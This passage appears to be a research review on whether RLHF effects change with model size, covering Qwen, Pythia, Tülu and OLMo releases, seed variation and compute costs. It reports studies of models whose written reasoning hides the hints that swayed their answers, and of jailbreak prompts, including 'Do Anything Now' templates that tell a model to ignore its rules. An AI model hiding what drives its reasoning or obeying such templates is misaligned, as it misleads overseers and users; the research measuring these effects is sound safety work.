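The reasoning versions show how a recipe comes to vary with size. Ordinary SFT left the 3B reasoning model verbose and repetitive, and it often failed to stop writing. Mistral therefore trained that model on a teacher model's probabilities instead, which made the later reinforcement learning more stable. But the poor result at 3B was itself an effect of size on post-training. When developers change the recipe because a small model responded badly, they remove the difference that a scale-by-RLHF study is meant to detect. Such changes are more likely than random ones to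 hide an interaction between size and RLHF.

*Ministral 3* also reports that students score better if their teacher in pretraining has already been post-trained. A developer who uses such a teacher produces a "base" model that has learned from an instruct model's outputs. The base model's r is not quite 0, so subtracting its score would remove part of the effect under study.

The public descriptions of some new models don't give enough detail to compare training across sizes. The overview in Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B, for example, lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", so a researcher can't tell from it whether the 4B and 9B models were trained the same way.

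### Twelve open models and a flat line

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), published in March 2026, looked for a size trend across mixed families. It tested 12 open reasoning models from nine families on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without hints, and then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the first model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches with an acknowledgement.

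The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young regressed them on the logarithm of active parameters (those used for each token) and got an R² of 0.07, so size accounted for about 7% of the variation between models. Two models of the same size, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, differed by 24.7 points, at 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than size does.

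The 24.7-point gap is good evidence that something other than size matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the training method is the cause, because the two models also differ in pretraining data and architecture.

The R² is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the 12 models has an undisclosed size, which leaves 11 points for the line. When refitted to Young's published figures, the line rises about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in active parameters, with a 95% interval from roughly −13 to +29, so the data are compatible with no effect of size, a moderate fall or a steep rise. Because all 12 are finished models with different recipes, even a precisely estimated slope of zero would not count against a trend in a matched series, just as d was 10 in the invented example although the line was flat.

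Young tested OLMo models at two sizes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the models come from different releases, 3 and 3.1. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 56.9%, 24.1 points below the 32B model. The gap between the two 32B models is about as large, and size can't be the cause there.

The result also depends on the scoring method. Young scored the same responses a second time by searching for key phrases and sending unclear cases to a panel of three models. By that method the 7B OLMo model scored 80.2% and the 32B model 71.9%, which reversed the apparent effect of size. The gap between the two 32B models shrank from 24.7 points to 5.4. Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first, and the 32B OLMo model dropped from third to ninth, although Young writes that the relative rankings are stable across the two methods.

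An earlier study put DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness at 39%, but Young measured 74.8%. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model may explain the difference. This 36-point gap for nominally the same model is larger than the gap between the two 32B models, so figures from different studies can't be pooled to fill in missing sizes.

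### The case for studying mixed families anyway

People use the released models, with whatever recipes the developers chose. A hospital deciding between Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B needs to know how those two models behave, not whether a difference comes from size or from distillation. Young's advice that safety teams should choose models with demonstrated faithfulness likewise relies on sound measurements, but not on any estimate of d.

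One could even argue that a matched recipe is the artificial case. Settings that suit a 52B model may be poor for a 13M one, and any competent developer would adjust them before releasing the small model. On this view, the size effect worth knowing is the one that remains after developers have tuned each model as well as they can, and mixed families measure it directly.

That position is reasonable for describing current models, but it doesn't transfer well to future ones. A trend across Qwen3 reflects the team's decision to distil every model up to 14B. If the team distils models up to 70B in the next family, the trend may disappear even though nothing about size or RLHF has changed. Anthropic's findings are interesting mainly as warnings about what RLHF does as models grow, and supporting such a warning requires an estimate of d.

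Mixed families can still provide some evidence about d if the direction of the bias is known. Training a 7B model on a 70B model's answers should make the two more alike. If they differ a lot after post-training but their base models did not, imitation is unlikely to be the reason, and an interaction becomes more plausible. The uneven KL penalty in Llama 2 Chat weakens this argument, which would be stronger for a family in which distillation was the only difference. A null result from such a family would be very weak evidence against an interaction, because imitation could have hidden it.

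Researchers can also restrict the comparison to sizes that share a recipe, such as the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B or the three Ministral 3 instruct models. Or they can put Qwen3's 14B base model through the four training stages used for the flagship models, which would show how much of the difference between 14B and 32B comes from the recipe. The Qwen team estimates that this would take about ten times as many GPU hours as distillation, and an outsider would also need the team's training data.

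## Can outside researchers train the missing series themselves?

Outside researchers can train a matched series of models with up to 12B parameters on rented hardware, and several groups have already trained parts of such a series. Most of those models were trained on preference pairs with DPO rather than RLHF, and most groups seem to have trained each size only once. Above 12B, the main obstacle is the base models, because pretraining one takes over a thousand times as much computation as the RLHF that follows.

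### Pythia models trained on Anthropic's comparisons

For *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues post-trained Pythia models on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public comparison data. Their Hugging Face model pages describe two versions, both trained for one pass through the data.

| | Helpful-only version | Full version |
| --- | --- | --- |
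| Data | helpfulness comparisons | all of hh-rlhf |
| Sizes with a DPO model | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | 70M, 160M, 410M, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B |
| Starting point for DPO | not given on the model pages | SFT model trained on the same data |
| Checkpoints from during training | uploaded | none on the main branch of the 2.8B model |

The full version may include other sizes too, since its collection has 13 items. It reaches 12B, but the main branch of *eleuther-pythia2.8b-hh-dpo* on Hugging Face has a single file of final weights. The helpful-only version has checkpoints but stops at 2.8B. Neither version therefore gives outsiders both a wide range of sizes and a record of how each model changed during training.

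Researchers also need to check which model each run started from. On the Hugging Face page for the 12B DPO model, the link to its SFT model leads to the 6.9B one. This is probably a copying mistake, since a 12B run can't start from 6.9B weights, but it leaves the 12B model without a clear baseline.

O'Mahony and colleagues built the models to study mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output after post-training. The usual example is ChatGPT repeating the same few jokes. They measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and how much its complete responses differ from one another. SFT and the reward-based step affected these two kinds of variety differently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites their paper as evidence that the reward-based step causes the collapse in creative tasks.

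Researchers could also use the series to test newer claims about size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that SFT reduces the variety of meaning in a model's output, and that this gets worse with scale. They could look for the same trend in the Pythia SFT models without training anything. Other researchers have already used the helpful-only DPO models to test whether written reasoning becomes less faithful with size.

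The other sets of models trained by outside researchers are smaller. *The Oracle Has Spoken* used SFT to train five sizes of Pythia, up to 6.9B, on example conversations, with 10,000 from each of three datasets. *More RLHF, More Trust?* trained three PPO policies, all against the same 6B preference model, which agreed with the human choice on 69% of test pairs.

### The algorithm can change the size trend

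An obvious reason for outsiders to choose DPO is that it requires little new code. *RLHF progress*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Interconnects, puts the change to existing training code at four to six lines. It is less clear whether a DPO series can replace an RLHF series, because the two methods may respond differently to model size.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Li trained the models on school maths problems from GSM8K, a public dataset with 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. SFT used correct worked solutions, while DPO and three related methods (IPO, KTO and SimPO) used pairs of model-written answers. The other three were reinforcement learning algorithms that sampled four answers to each problem, and Li ran them only at 0.5B and 1.5B. All runs shared the same code, optimizer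 and learning rate.

The table gives the change in test accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points, for the six algorithms that worked reasonably well:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model's accuracy | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | +14.4 | +23.2 | +7.7 | +0.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 | +17.9 | +3.8 | +8.0 |
| IPO | +14.9 | +21.1 | – | +5.5 |
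| KTO | +14.3 | +20.0 | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| SimPO | +6.5 | +7.5 | −3.8 | +10.0 |
| SGRPO (reinforcement learning) | +12.9 | +26.8 | – | – |

SimPO gained the least of these six at 1.5B but the most at 7B, where SFT fell to last place. The four methods tested at both 3B and 7B ranked in exactly the opposite order at the larger size.

The comparison between rows matters most for a replication. From 1.5B to 7B, the gain from DPO shrank by 9.9 points, while the gain from SimPO grew by 2.5. Two researchers with the same models and problems could disagree about whether preference training matters more in larger models simply because they chose different algorithms. From 0.5B to 1.5B, the gain from DPO grew by 3.5 points, while the gain from SGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, grew by 13.9. If RLHF on human preferences behaves like SGRPO here, researchers using a DPO series could badly underestimate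 how much the effect of RLHF depends on model size.

That is still very uncertain, because PPO wasn't one of the eight algorithms, the training involved no human preferences, and the task was maths. Li also started from Qwen's instruction-tuned models, not its base models.

The reversal also depends partly on how Li scored the answers. The figures above count an answer only if it is in the required format. Under a more lenient scorer, the 3B starting model gets 62.9% instead of 10.7%, and SFT, DPO and SimPO each lower its score by 19 to 22 points. At 7B, DPO ranks first of five under the lenient scorer, SimPO fourth and SFT still last. The ranking changes with size under both scorers, but SimPO's rise to first place comes largely from better formatting.

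Another difference is that Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated every parameter. Li also tried LoRA at 3B and got nearly the same results as with full training. LoRA is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal, although it could still behave differently at 7B, where full training was beyond the available hardware.

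### How much identically trained models differ

Li's study also shows how easily a team can think it has repeated a run when it hasn't. Li set several random seeds for each supervised or preference-trained model. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, but a default in the data-loading code ignored the seeds and used the same order every time. Nearly all the repeats gave identical scores, so the results looked perfectly stable.

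With the fault corrected, two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The starting model scored 10.7%, so DPO appeared to add 5.8 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs with working seeds, so each 7B result is effectively a single run.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this kind of variation in safety behaviour. They started from 1B base models that others had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. They put each base model through the SFT and DPO stages of an Ai2 recipe twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get past safety training, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

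They then calculated how closely two models agreed about which prompts worked, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Order of examples in post-training | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 |

Two models from the same base model were nearly interchangeable, but two from separate pretraining runs on the same data were not. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new model agreed with the original barely more than a model with a different seed would.

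A size trend usually concerns the average rate. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in this rate between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of post-training examples 19%. These shares are rough (the interval for the data runs from 12% to 70%). If they are accurate, the pretraining run accounts for 63% of the variance that remains when the data is held fixed (32 ÷ 51). Repeating only the post-training, which is the affordable option, would reveal just the other 37%.

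Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning stages of the recipe. RLHF could add more variation than DPO, because chance differences in early responses change what the policy learns from next.

### What one run per size can show

A model's score on a test has three parts:

score = trend at that size + luck of the training run + measurement error

More test questions reduce the measurement error but not the luck of a training run. With a single run per size, researchers can't tell how much of a difference between sizes is due to luck, because they can't see how much results vary between runs of the same size.

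Suppose chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 points, about what Li found for DPO at 3B. With one run at each size, the difference between two sizes then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points (2 × √2), so a gap of up to 5.5 points in either direction could easily be chance. Averaging four runs at each size halves that 5.5-point margin to about 2.8 points. The same arithmetic applies to the difference between two RLHF gains if the baselines add no chance variation.

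More sizes make some claims easier to support. If size has no effect, three models will still fall in perfect order, rising or falling, one time in three by chance. For eight models it is about one time in 20,000, so a steady rise across eight sizes is convincing even with one run each. But a jump at 22B or a change of direction at 13B depends on one or two models, and the other sizes do little to rule out chance as the cause. These are also the claims in Anthropic's work that outsiders would most like to test.

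A few repeated runs already exist. Chang and colleagues have released their post-trained models at 150M, 300M and 1B, including 12 models at each size that share the same pretraining data. The series is short and uses DPO, but researchers can use it to measure both the variation between runs and the trend across sizes. EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that produced Pythia, has also released base models retrained with other seeds, including nine extra copies of the 160M model. Applying RLHF to the original and all nine copies would show how much a result at that size depends on the pretraining run. For a 12B model, researchers would have to assume that the variation is similar to that at 160M or pay for another pretraining run.

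### What the RLHF would cost

Counting arithmetic operations (FLOP) gives a rough lower bound. Anthropic's main runs in 2022 used about 506,000 prompts. At an assumed total of 300 tokens for each prompt and its response, one run processes about 152 million tokens.

For a model with N parameters, reading or generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes about 6N. Each token in an RLHF run goes through four steps:

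- The policy generates it (2N).
- A preference model of the same size scores it (2N).
- The frozen starting model processes it for the KL penalty (2N).
- The policy trains on it (6N).

That makes 12N FLOP per token. For a 12B policy, the run takes 12 × 12 billion × 152 million, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An A100, the standard data-centre GPU of that period, can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second at the usual precision. The table's figures are based on an assumed 40% of that speed and an assumed cost of $3 an hour, the price Li used for a newer GPU.

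| Policy size | FLOP | A100-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12B | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 49 | $150 |
| 70B | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 280 | $850 |
| 175B | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 710 | $2,100 |

Real training runs take more compute than these ideal estimates. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) trained Pythia and Llama models with DPO and related methods, partly on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons. Each model took 3 to 12 hours on eight A100s, or 24 to 96 A100-hours. The same kind of estimate, adjusted for DPO, gives 21 A100-hours for a 12B model on that data. The longest run took over four times that, even if it was for Pythia 12B, the largest model in the suite.

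The actual cost of PPO should exceed the ideal by more, because GPUs are inefficient at generating text one token at a time. PPO implementations also usually train an extra network to predict the reward, which the 12N estimate leaves out. But even at twenty times the ideal cost, a 12B run would cost only about $3,000 and a 175B run about $43,000.

Memory is a bigger problem for large policies. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A 12B policy therefore needs about 190 GB, which fits on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. A 175B policy needs 2.8 TB, or at least 35 such GPUs, before adding the preference model and the frozen starting model. A university group may have the money for the computation but not have access to enough connected GPUs.

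Repeating runs takes little compute at small sizes. Anthropic's 2023 series had six sizes from 810M to 22B, totaling 47B parameters, so three extra runs of all six would take less compute than one run at 175B. But if every policy trains against a shared 52B preference model, scoring takes most of the compute in the small runs, and an 810M run needs nearly 12 times as much as it would with a preference model of its own size.

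The search for good settings can cost far more than the final runs. In Weights & Biases' *Report (draft)*, the OpenAssistant project, which built an open chat model, counted 9,213 A100-hours of SFT experiments on Pythia 12B and three LLaMA models. At $3 an hour, those experiments would cost about $28,000, and SFT is much simpler than PPO.

### One recipe can damage the smallest models

The helpful-only Pythia series shows why searching for settings matters. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The DPO scores come from the model pages, and the base scores come from Biderman and colleagues, who measured them about two-thirds of the way through pretraining.

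| Size | Base model | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 21.4% | 3.1% |
| 160M | 36.8% | 10.3% |
| 2.8B | 63.3% | 62.6% |

The 2.8B model was almost unaffected, but the 70M model lost most of its ability on this test. Some of the loss could have happened late in pretraining or in an SFT stage. Whenever it happened, a test of a safety-relevant behaviour across these DPO models could show a strong size trend simply because the small models can no longer follow the question. Researchers should test ability first and consider leaving out the smallest sizes.

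One possible cause is a learning rate that was too high for small models. Another is too much pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, reports that a 1B model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion, and attributes the drop to the extra pretraining.

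Pythia's developers trained every size on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model. The 1B model trained on 3 trillion tokens had 3,000 per parameter. If this ratio is what matters, the smallest Pythia models may be past the point where fine-tuning becomes harmful, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation on them. Anthropic's 13M model, at about 31,000 tokens per parameter, would have had the same problem more severely.

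Tuning the learning rate separately at each size would probably prevent some of the damage, but the settings would then differ between sizes. A reasonable compromise is to try the same list of learning rates at every size and pick the best by the same rule, such as the highest preference-model score within a fixed KL limit. The rule shouldn't involve the safety behaviour under study, or the tuning could create the trend. Publishing the discarded runs would let others see whether the trend depends on the choice of learning rate.

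### Preference data, base models and incentives

Replacing the 52B comparisons with ones suited to small policies would also be expensive. At an assumed $1 each, a new set as large as Anthropic's static one (about 140,000 comparisons) would cost $140,000, many times the cost of the RLHF runs up to 12B. A separate set for each of eight sizes would cost over $1 million. A language model could do the judging for much less, but then the feedback wouldn't be human. It might be enough to have an AI judge label responses from every size and have people label a sample from each size to check whether the judge is less reliable on garbled responses.

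Above 12B, a new series needs base models trained with the same recipe as the smaller ones. With Anthropic's 400 billion pretraining tokens, pretraining takes about 1,300 times as much compute as RLHF at any model size (6N × 400 billion versus 12N × 152 million). Extending Pythia to 22B and 52B with its own 300 billion tokens would take nearly 300,000 A100-hours under the same assumptions, or around $900,000, for one run at each size.

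Starting from the OPT suite would cost less. It has base models at 13B, 30B, 66B and 175B, as well as smaller sizes, so its range includes both sizes at which Anthropic's results change. It has few pretraining checkpoints, but testing whether the effect of RLHF depends on size doesn't require them.

Software used to be a serious problem. When EleutherAI and the post-training company SynthLabs added SFT, DPO and preference-model training to EleutherAI's large-scale training library, they said a lack of scalable, robust tools was the bottleneck for research on preference learning at scale. Their release did not include reinforcement learning that samples from the model during training, which they listed as future work. Li's framework now supports 51 algorithms, including PPO, but he tested it only on models of up to 7B parameters, and ran reinforcement learning only up to 1.5B.

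The incentives may be harder to fix. Companies prefer to tune each model separately, and an academic team would spend months on models that few people want to use, to check results from 2022 and 2023. If it found no trend, reviewers could blame its weaker training recipe. Releasing a careful post-trained series also isn't enough to attract an audience. Hugging Face showed 323 downloads in a month for the full-data DPO version of Pythia 160M, while a later listing for the base model showed 2.85 million, though many of the base model's downloads are probably automated.

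### What a new series should state

Much of the value of a series depends on its documentation, which costs little compared with the training. Someone who wants to use it to test a scale-by-RLHF claim needs the following information for every size:

- The base checkpoint, its parameter count with and without embeddings, its ratio of width to layers, and the number of pretraining tokens.
- The model at step 0 of reinforcement learning, released as a download, with an account of any SFT or distillation that came before it and which model wrote the examples.
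- The algorithm, the KL coefficient, the response length limit and how often each sample was reused.
- The size of the preference model, whether all policies shared it, and its accuracy on responses from each policy size as well as on the original test pairs.
- Who or what compared the responses, and which models wrote them.
- How the team chose the learning rate, including how many values it tried at each size and what it was trying to maximise.
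- The amount of training in both steps and KL, with checkpoints close enough together that others can compare sizes at equal KL.
- The number of independent runs, which random choices differed between them, and evidence that the seeds really took effect.
- Every run that failed or stopped early, with the reason.
- Scores on a few ordinary ability tests before and after RLHF, using the same prompt format and scoring rule at every size.

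## What do the OLMo and Tulu releases make possible?

Ai2, the non-profit institute behind OLMo, publishes versions of its language models from after each stage of post-training, along with the data and code. Outsiders can therefore measure what each stage changed, at two to four sizes in most families. This comes closer to the grid of model size against RLHF than Llama 2 Chat or Qwen3 does. However, the training differs from Anthropic's. An AI judge made most of the preference judgements, DPO replaced PPO, and the reinforcement learning mainly rewards answers that a program can check. Ai2 also changed some data and settings between sizes.

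### Sizes, stages and checkpoints

Ai2 post-trains Meta's base models under the name Tülu. It both pretrains and post-trains OLMo, so OLMo's whole training history is public.

| Release | Sizes | Base models | Stages to download | Preference data | Checkpoints during reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 2 (2023) | 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 2 | SFT, DPO | one public set | no such stage |
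| Tülu 2.5 (2024) | 13B | Llama 2 | DPO, PPO | several sets, for comparison | unclear |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | one mix per size | none listed |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | one mix per size | one, at 1B |
| OLMo 3 Instruct (2025) | 7B, 32B | OLMo 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | one mix listed for both sizes | promised |
| OLMo 3 Think (2025) | 7B, 32B | OLMo 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | one mix per size | promised |
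| OLMo 3 RL-Zero (2025) | 7B | OLMo 3 | RLVR only | none | yes |

Ai2's public library Open Instruct contains the post-training code for Tülu 3 and both OLMo families. Ai2's newest series, Olmicro, has no post-trained models.

The Tülu 2 report, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), shows why it helps to have the model from before preference training. DPO made answers 15% longer at 7B and 37% longer at 13B. The increase was larger at 13B because that model's answers started out shorter, and after DPO the two models wrote answers of almost the same length. A researcher with only the finished models would see no effect of size on length and would miss the larger increase at 13B, which may just mean that DPO pushes every model towards a similar length.

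Anthropic's 2023 series also had checkpoints along each reinforcement learning run, which are harder to find in the OLMo and Tulu releases. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that used many of Ai2's models, lists one extra checkpoint for OLMo 2 1B, between two rounds of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model without SFT or DPO, does have a sequence of checkpoints. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of why reasoning models write "wait" so often, plots these checkpoints by training step. It leaves the final model off the axis because Ai2 didn't document its step, which is somewhere after 1,900.

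RL-Zero exists only at 7B, so it fills one row of the grid. Its base model had also already been trained on some instruction data and reasoning traces. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 deliberately included them in the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training.

### The Tülu 3 recipe

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step post-training process. OLMo 2's post-training is based on it, and OLMo 3 keeps the same order of stages.

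The team gathered about 23 million prompts, nearly all of them maths problems from one large dataset, but used only a small fraction. To fill gaps, they had GPT-4o write new problems from the point of view of invented people, such as a machine learning researcher. They also looked for training prompts that overlapped with their test questions, and removed either those prompts or the whole dataset they came from.

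In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the base model trains for two passes on 939,344 prompts with example responses written by people or by strong models such as GPT-4o. About 111,000 of the prompts (12%), including some harmless requests that look harmful, deal with safety or with requests that a model should decline.

To build the preference data for DPO, the team sampled responses to each prompt from four models in a pool. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means. Some pairs include a response from the Tülu SFT model. These pairs are "on-policy", meaning that the model learns partly from its own output.

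The team used a version of DPO that corrects for length, by dividing each response's implicit score by its number of tokens:

score = (β ÷ length) × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

With β = 5, a 200-token response whose log-probability has risen by 20 scores 0.5, and so does a 50-token response whose log-probability has risen by 5. Under ordinary DPO, the long response would score four times as high as the short one. Human and AI judges both tend to favour long answers, so the correction for length should reduce the pressure towards longer responses.

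In the next stage, **RLVR**, the model generates answers to 29,946 prompts, and a program checks them. Half the prompts are maths problems from the training sets of the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and half are instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a required number of paragraphs. The reward is 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a KL penalty in both cases. PPO updates the model, as in the early RLHF papers. Lambert and colleagues also trained an 8B preference model, but they used it only to initialise the part of PPO that predicts future reward. When they tried adding its scores to the reward, results got noisier.

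### How well the sizes match

The order of stages is the same at all three sizes of Tülu 3. Many of the settings are not.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SFT runs to choose from | 5 | 3 | not given |
| Preference pairs | 271,409 | 334,302 | not given |
| DPO learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| RLVR prompts | maths and instructions | maths and instructions | MATH only |
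| RLVR learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| RLVR batch size | 224 | 640 | 1,856 |

Lambert and colleagues lowered the learning rate for larger models to train them with a "lighter touch". This is normal practice, but it could hide an effect of post-training that grows with model size. The lower learning rate seems to have mattered most in the RLVR stage. The 70B model's KL stayed well below 1 throughout the run, which the team attributed to the low learning rate. The final 70B model is therefore almost the same as the DPO model, so we can learn little about what reinforcement learning does at 70B by comparing the two. The paper also gives this run's KL coefficient as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, so anyone repeating the run has to guess which value is correct.

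Such differences could easily mislead someone comparing MATH scores across sizes. RLVR raised the scores by 1.7 points at 8B, 0.7 at 70B and 7.4 at 405B. The larger gain at 405B is not good evidence of an effect that appears only in very large models, because during RLVR that model trained only on MATH problems, which made up a quarter of the prompts at the other sizes. DPO had also just lowered its score by 3.5 points, so part of the gain was a recovery.

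The DPO data also differ between the 8B and 70B models. Six sources appear in both mixes and supply 93% of the pairs at 8B and 75% at 70B. Only the 8B mix has the 19,890 pairs built around invented people, and only the 70B mix has 82,783 pairs from real user prompts that the team had left out of SFT. The team chose the mix for each size based on its average score on their development tests.

The 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models share one SFT mix, and the 1B and 32B models share a later one (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Ai2 cut the mix from 939,344 prompts to 866,138, partly by removing prompts that mention a date cutoff, because the earlier models had started making up cutoffs and opening answers with "As an AI language model". It also dropped synthetic maths problems on which five sampled answers produced no majority. A test of how models describe themselves might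 therefore find a difference between 1B and 7B that comes from the filter rather than from size. For SFT, the safest comparison is 1B against 32B, which have the same data and a 32-fold difference in size.

Ai2 used the same procedure to build OLMo 2's preference pairs at every size, but the pairs themselves differ. The four mixes each contain between 366,700 and 378,300 prompts, drawn from the same families of sources. Ai2 sampled responses from development versions of the 7B and 13B models to build an independent set for each. The 1B model's pairs also appear to include responses from its own SFT version.

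This reduces the mismatch in Anthropic's series, where small policies learned from comparisons between 52B responses, but differences between sizes could then come from the preference pairs rather than from size itself. Suppose a 1B model's responses are so poor that the judge nearly always picks the other model's response. DPO would then teach the 1B model to imitate stronger models, while a 32B model with better responses would get finer corrections to its own style. This is a small concern for Tülu 3, because on-policy pairs make up only 7% of the 8B mix and 6% of the 70B mix. A researcher could check for this effect in either family by training one size on another size's pairs.

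OLMo 3 Instruct may be the closest match so far. Ai2 lists a single set of SFT, DPO and RL data for both sizes, whereas the Think models have separate sets. The base models were also trained on similar amounts of text in the main pretraining phase, about 5.5 trillion tokens for the 32B and apparently 5.9 trillion for the 7B. But the series has only two sizes, less than a factor of five apart, and the 32B Instruct model belongs to the later 3.1 release. Apertus 1.5 covers a wider range, from 8B to 70B, but also has only two main sizes.

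### What the stage checkpoints show

Lambert and colleagues report a safety score after every stage of Tülu 3's training. The score is the average of six tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, two of which also test whether it answers harmless ones.

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

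DPO lowered the score at every size, by 5.9, 5.4 and 2.2 points. This may be because GPT-4o's four ratings didn't include harmlessness, whereas Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses for harmfulness separately. If GPT-4o gave credit for following instructions, a response that complied with a disguised harmful request could be rated above a refusal. The 405B model's smaller loss is hard to interpret because the model started from a much lower score and had its own preference mix.

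Most of the drop in safety at 8B and 70B came from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. One of the six tests wraps harmful requests in "Do Anything Now" templates, which tell the model to ignore its rules. DPO cut the score on this test from 88.3% to 69.7% at 8B and from 93.7% to 69.0% at 70B, so the loss was 6.1 points larger in the bigger model. Comparisons like this are needed to tell whether size changes the effects of post-training, but the test has only 300 prompts. If the four scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the 6.1-point difference is about 4.4 points, not counting random variation between training runs. The data clearly show that DPO weakened resistance to these prompts at both sizes, but they don't show that size made the loss worse.

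The choice of random seed could matter here too. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT with several seeds at each size and kept the best run. Average scores across their whole test suite ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 at 8B, but from 70.0 to 72.6 at 70B.

Outsiders have used the checkpoints at a single size to find out which stage causes a change. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras took 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and sampled 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks, from maths to creative writing. They measured how far apart the 16 outputs were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

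| Line of OLMo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training and ended up with about the same diversity, but they lost diversity at different stages. The paper attributes this to the data. Two teacher models wrote all the Think SFT responses, while the Instruct responses came from a wider range of sources. That explanation is plausible but not fully tested, because Ai2 started Instruct SFT from the Think SFT model. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore a 62% loss followed by a partial recovery, and some of that recovery could come from training the model again, regardless of the data.

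The small average effect of reinforcement learning here is weak evidence about how RLHF with a preference model would affect diversity. The reward was for correct maths, which gives a model little reason to write the same kind of story every time. The results therefore may not contradict earlier work on creative tasks, which blamed the reward-based step for the loss of variety. On GSM8K, where the reward does apply, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line. On story-writing, RL-Zero kept almost all its diversity but beat the base model only about half the time, while the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of theirs and won over 97% of comparisons.

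*Represented but misread*, published in November 2026, also used stage checkpoints to find where in training a change occurred. Laubrock gave German texts to six open base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. He measured the models' sensitivity with d′, which is 0 for random guessing and rises as the answers better separate human from AI texts. He also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to test whether that state contained the information needed to tell the texts apart.

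The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers didn't, and post-training lowered sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, the drop happened during SFT. When Laubrock asked whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers of several base models that had done badly. So SFT can make one kind of judgement worse and another better, without any preference training.

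SFT could therefore also cause a size trend that looks like an effect of RLHF. Researchers can check this by testing the SFT model that Ai2 released at each size. Neither study has done this across sizes, but OLMo 2's four sizes would allow it without new training.

### Retraining with one change

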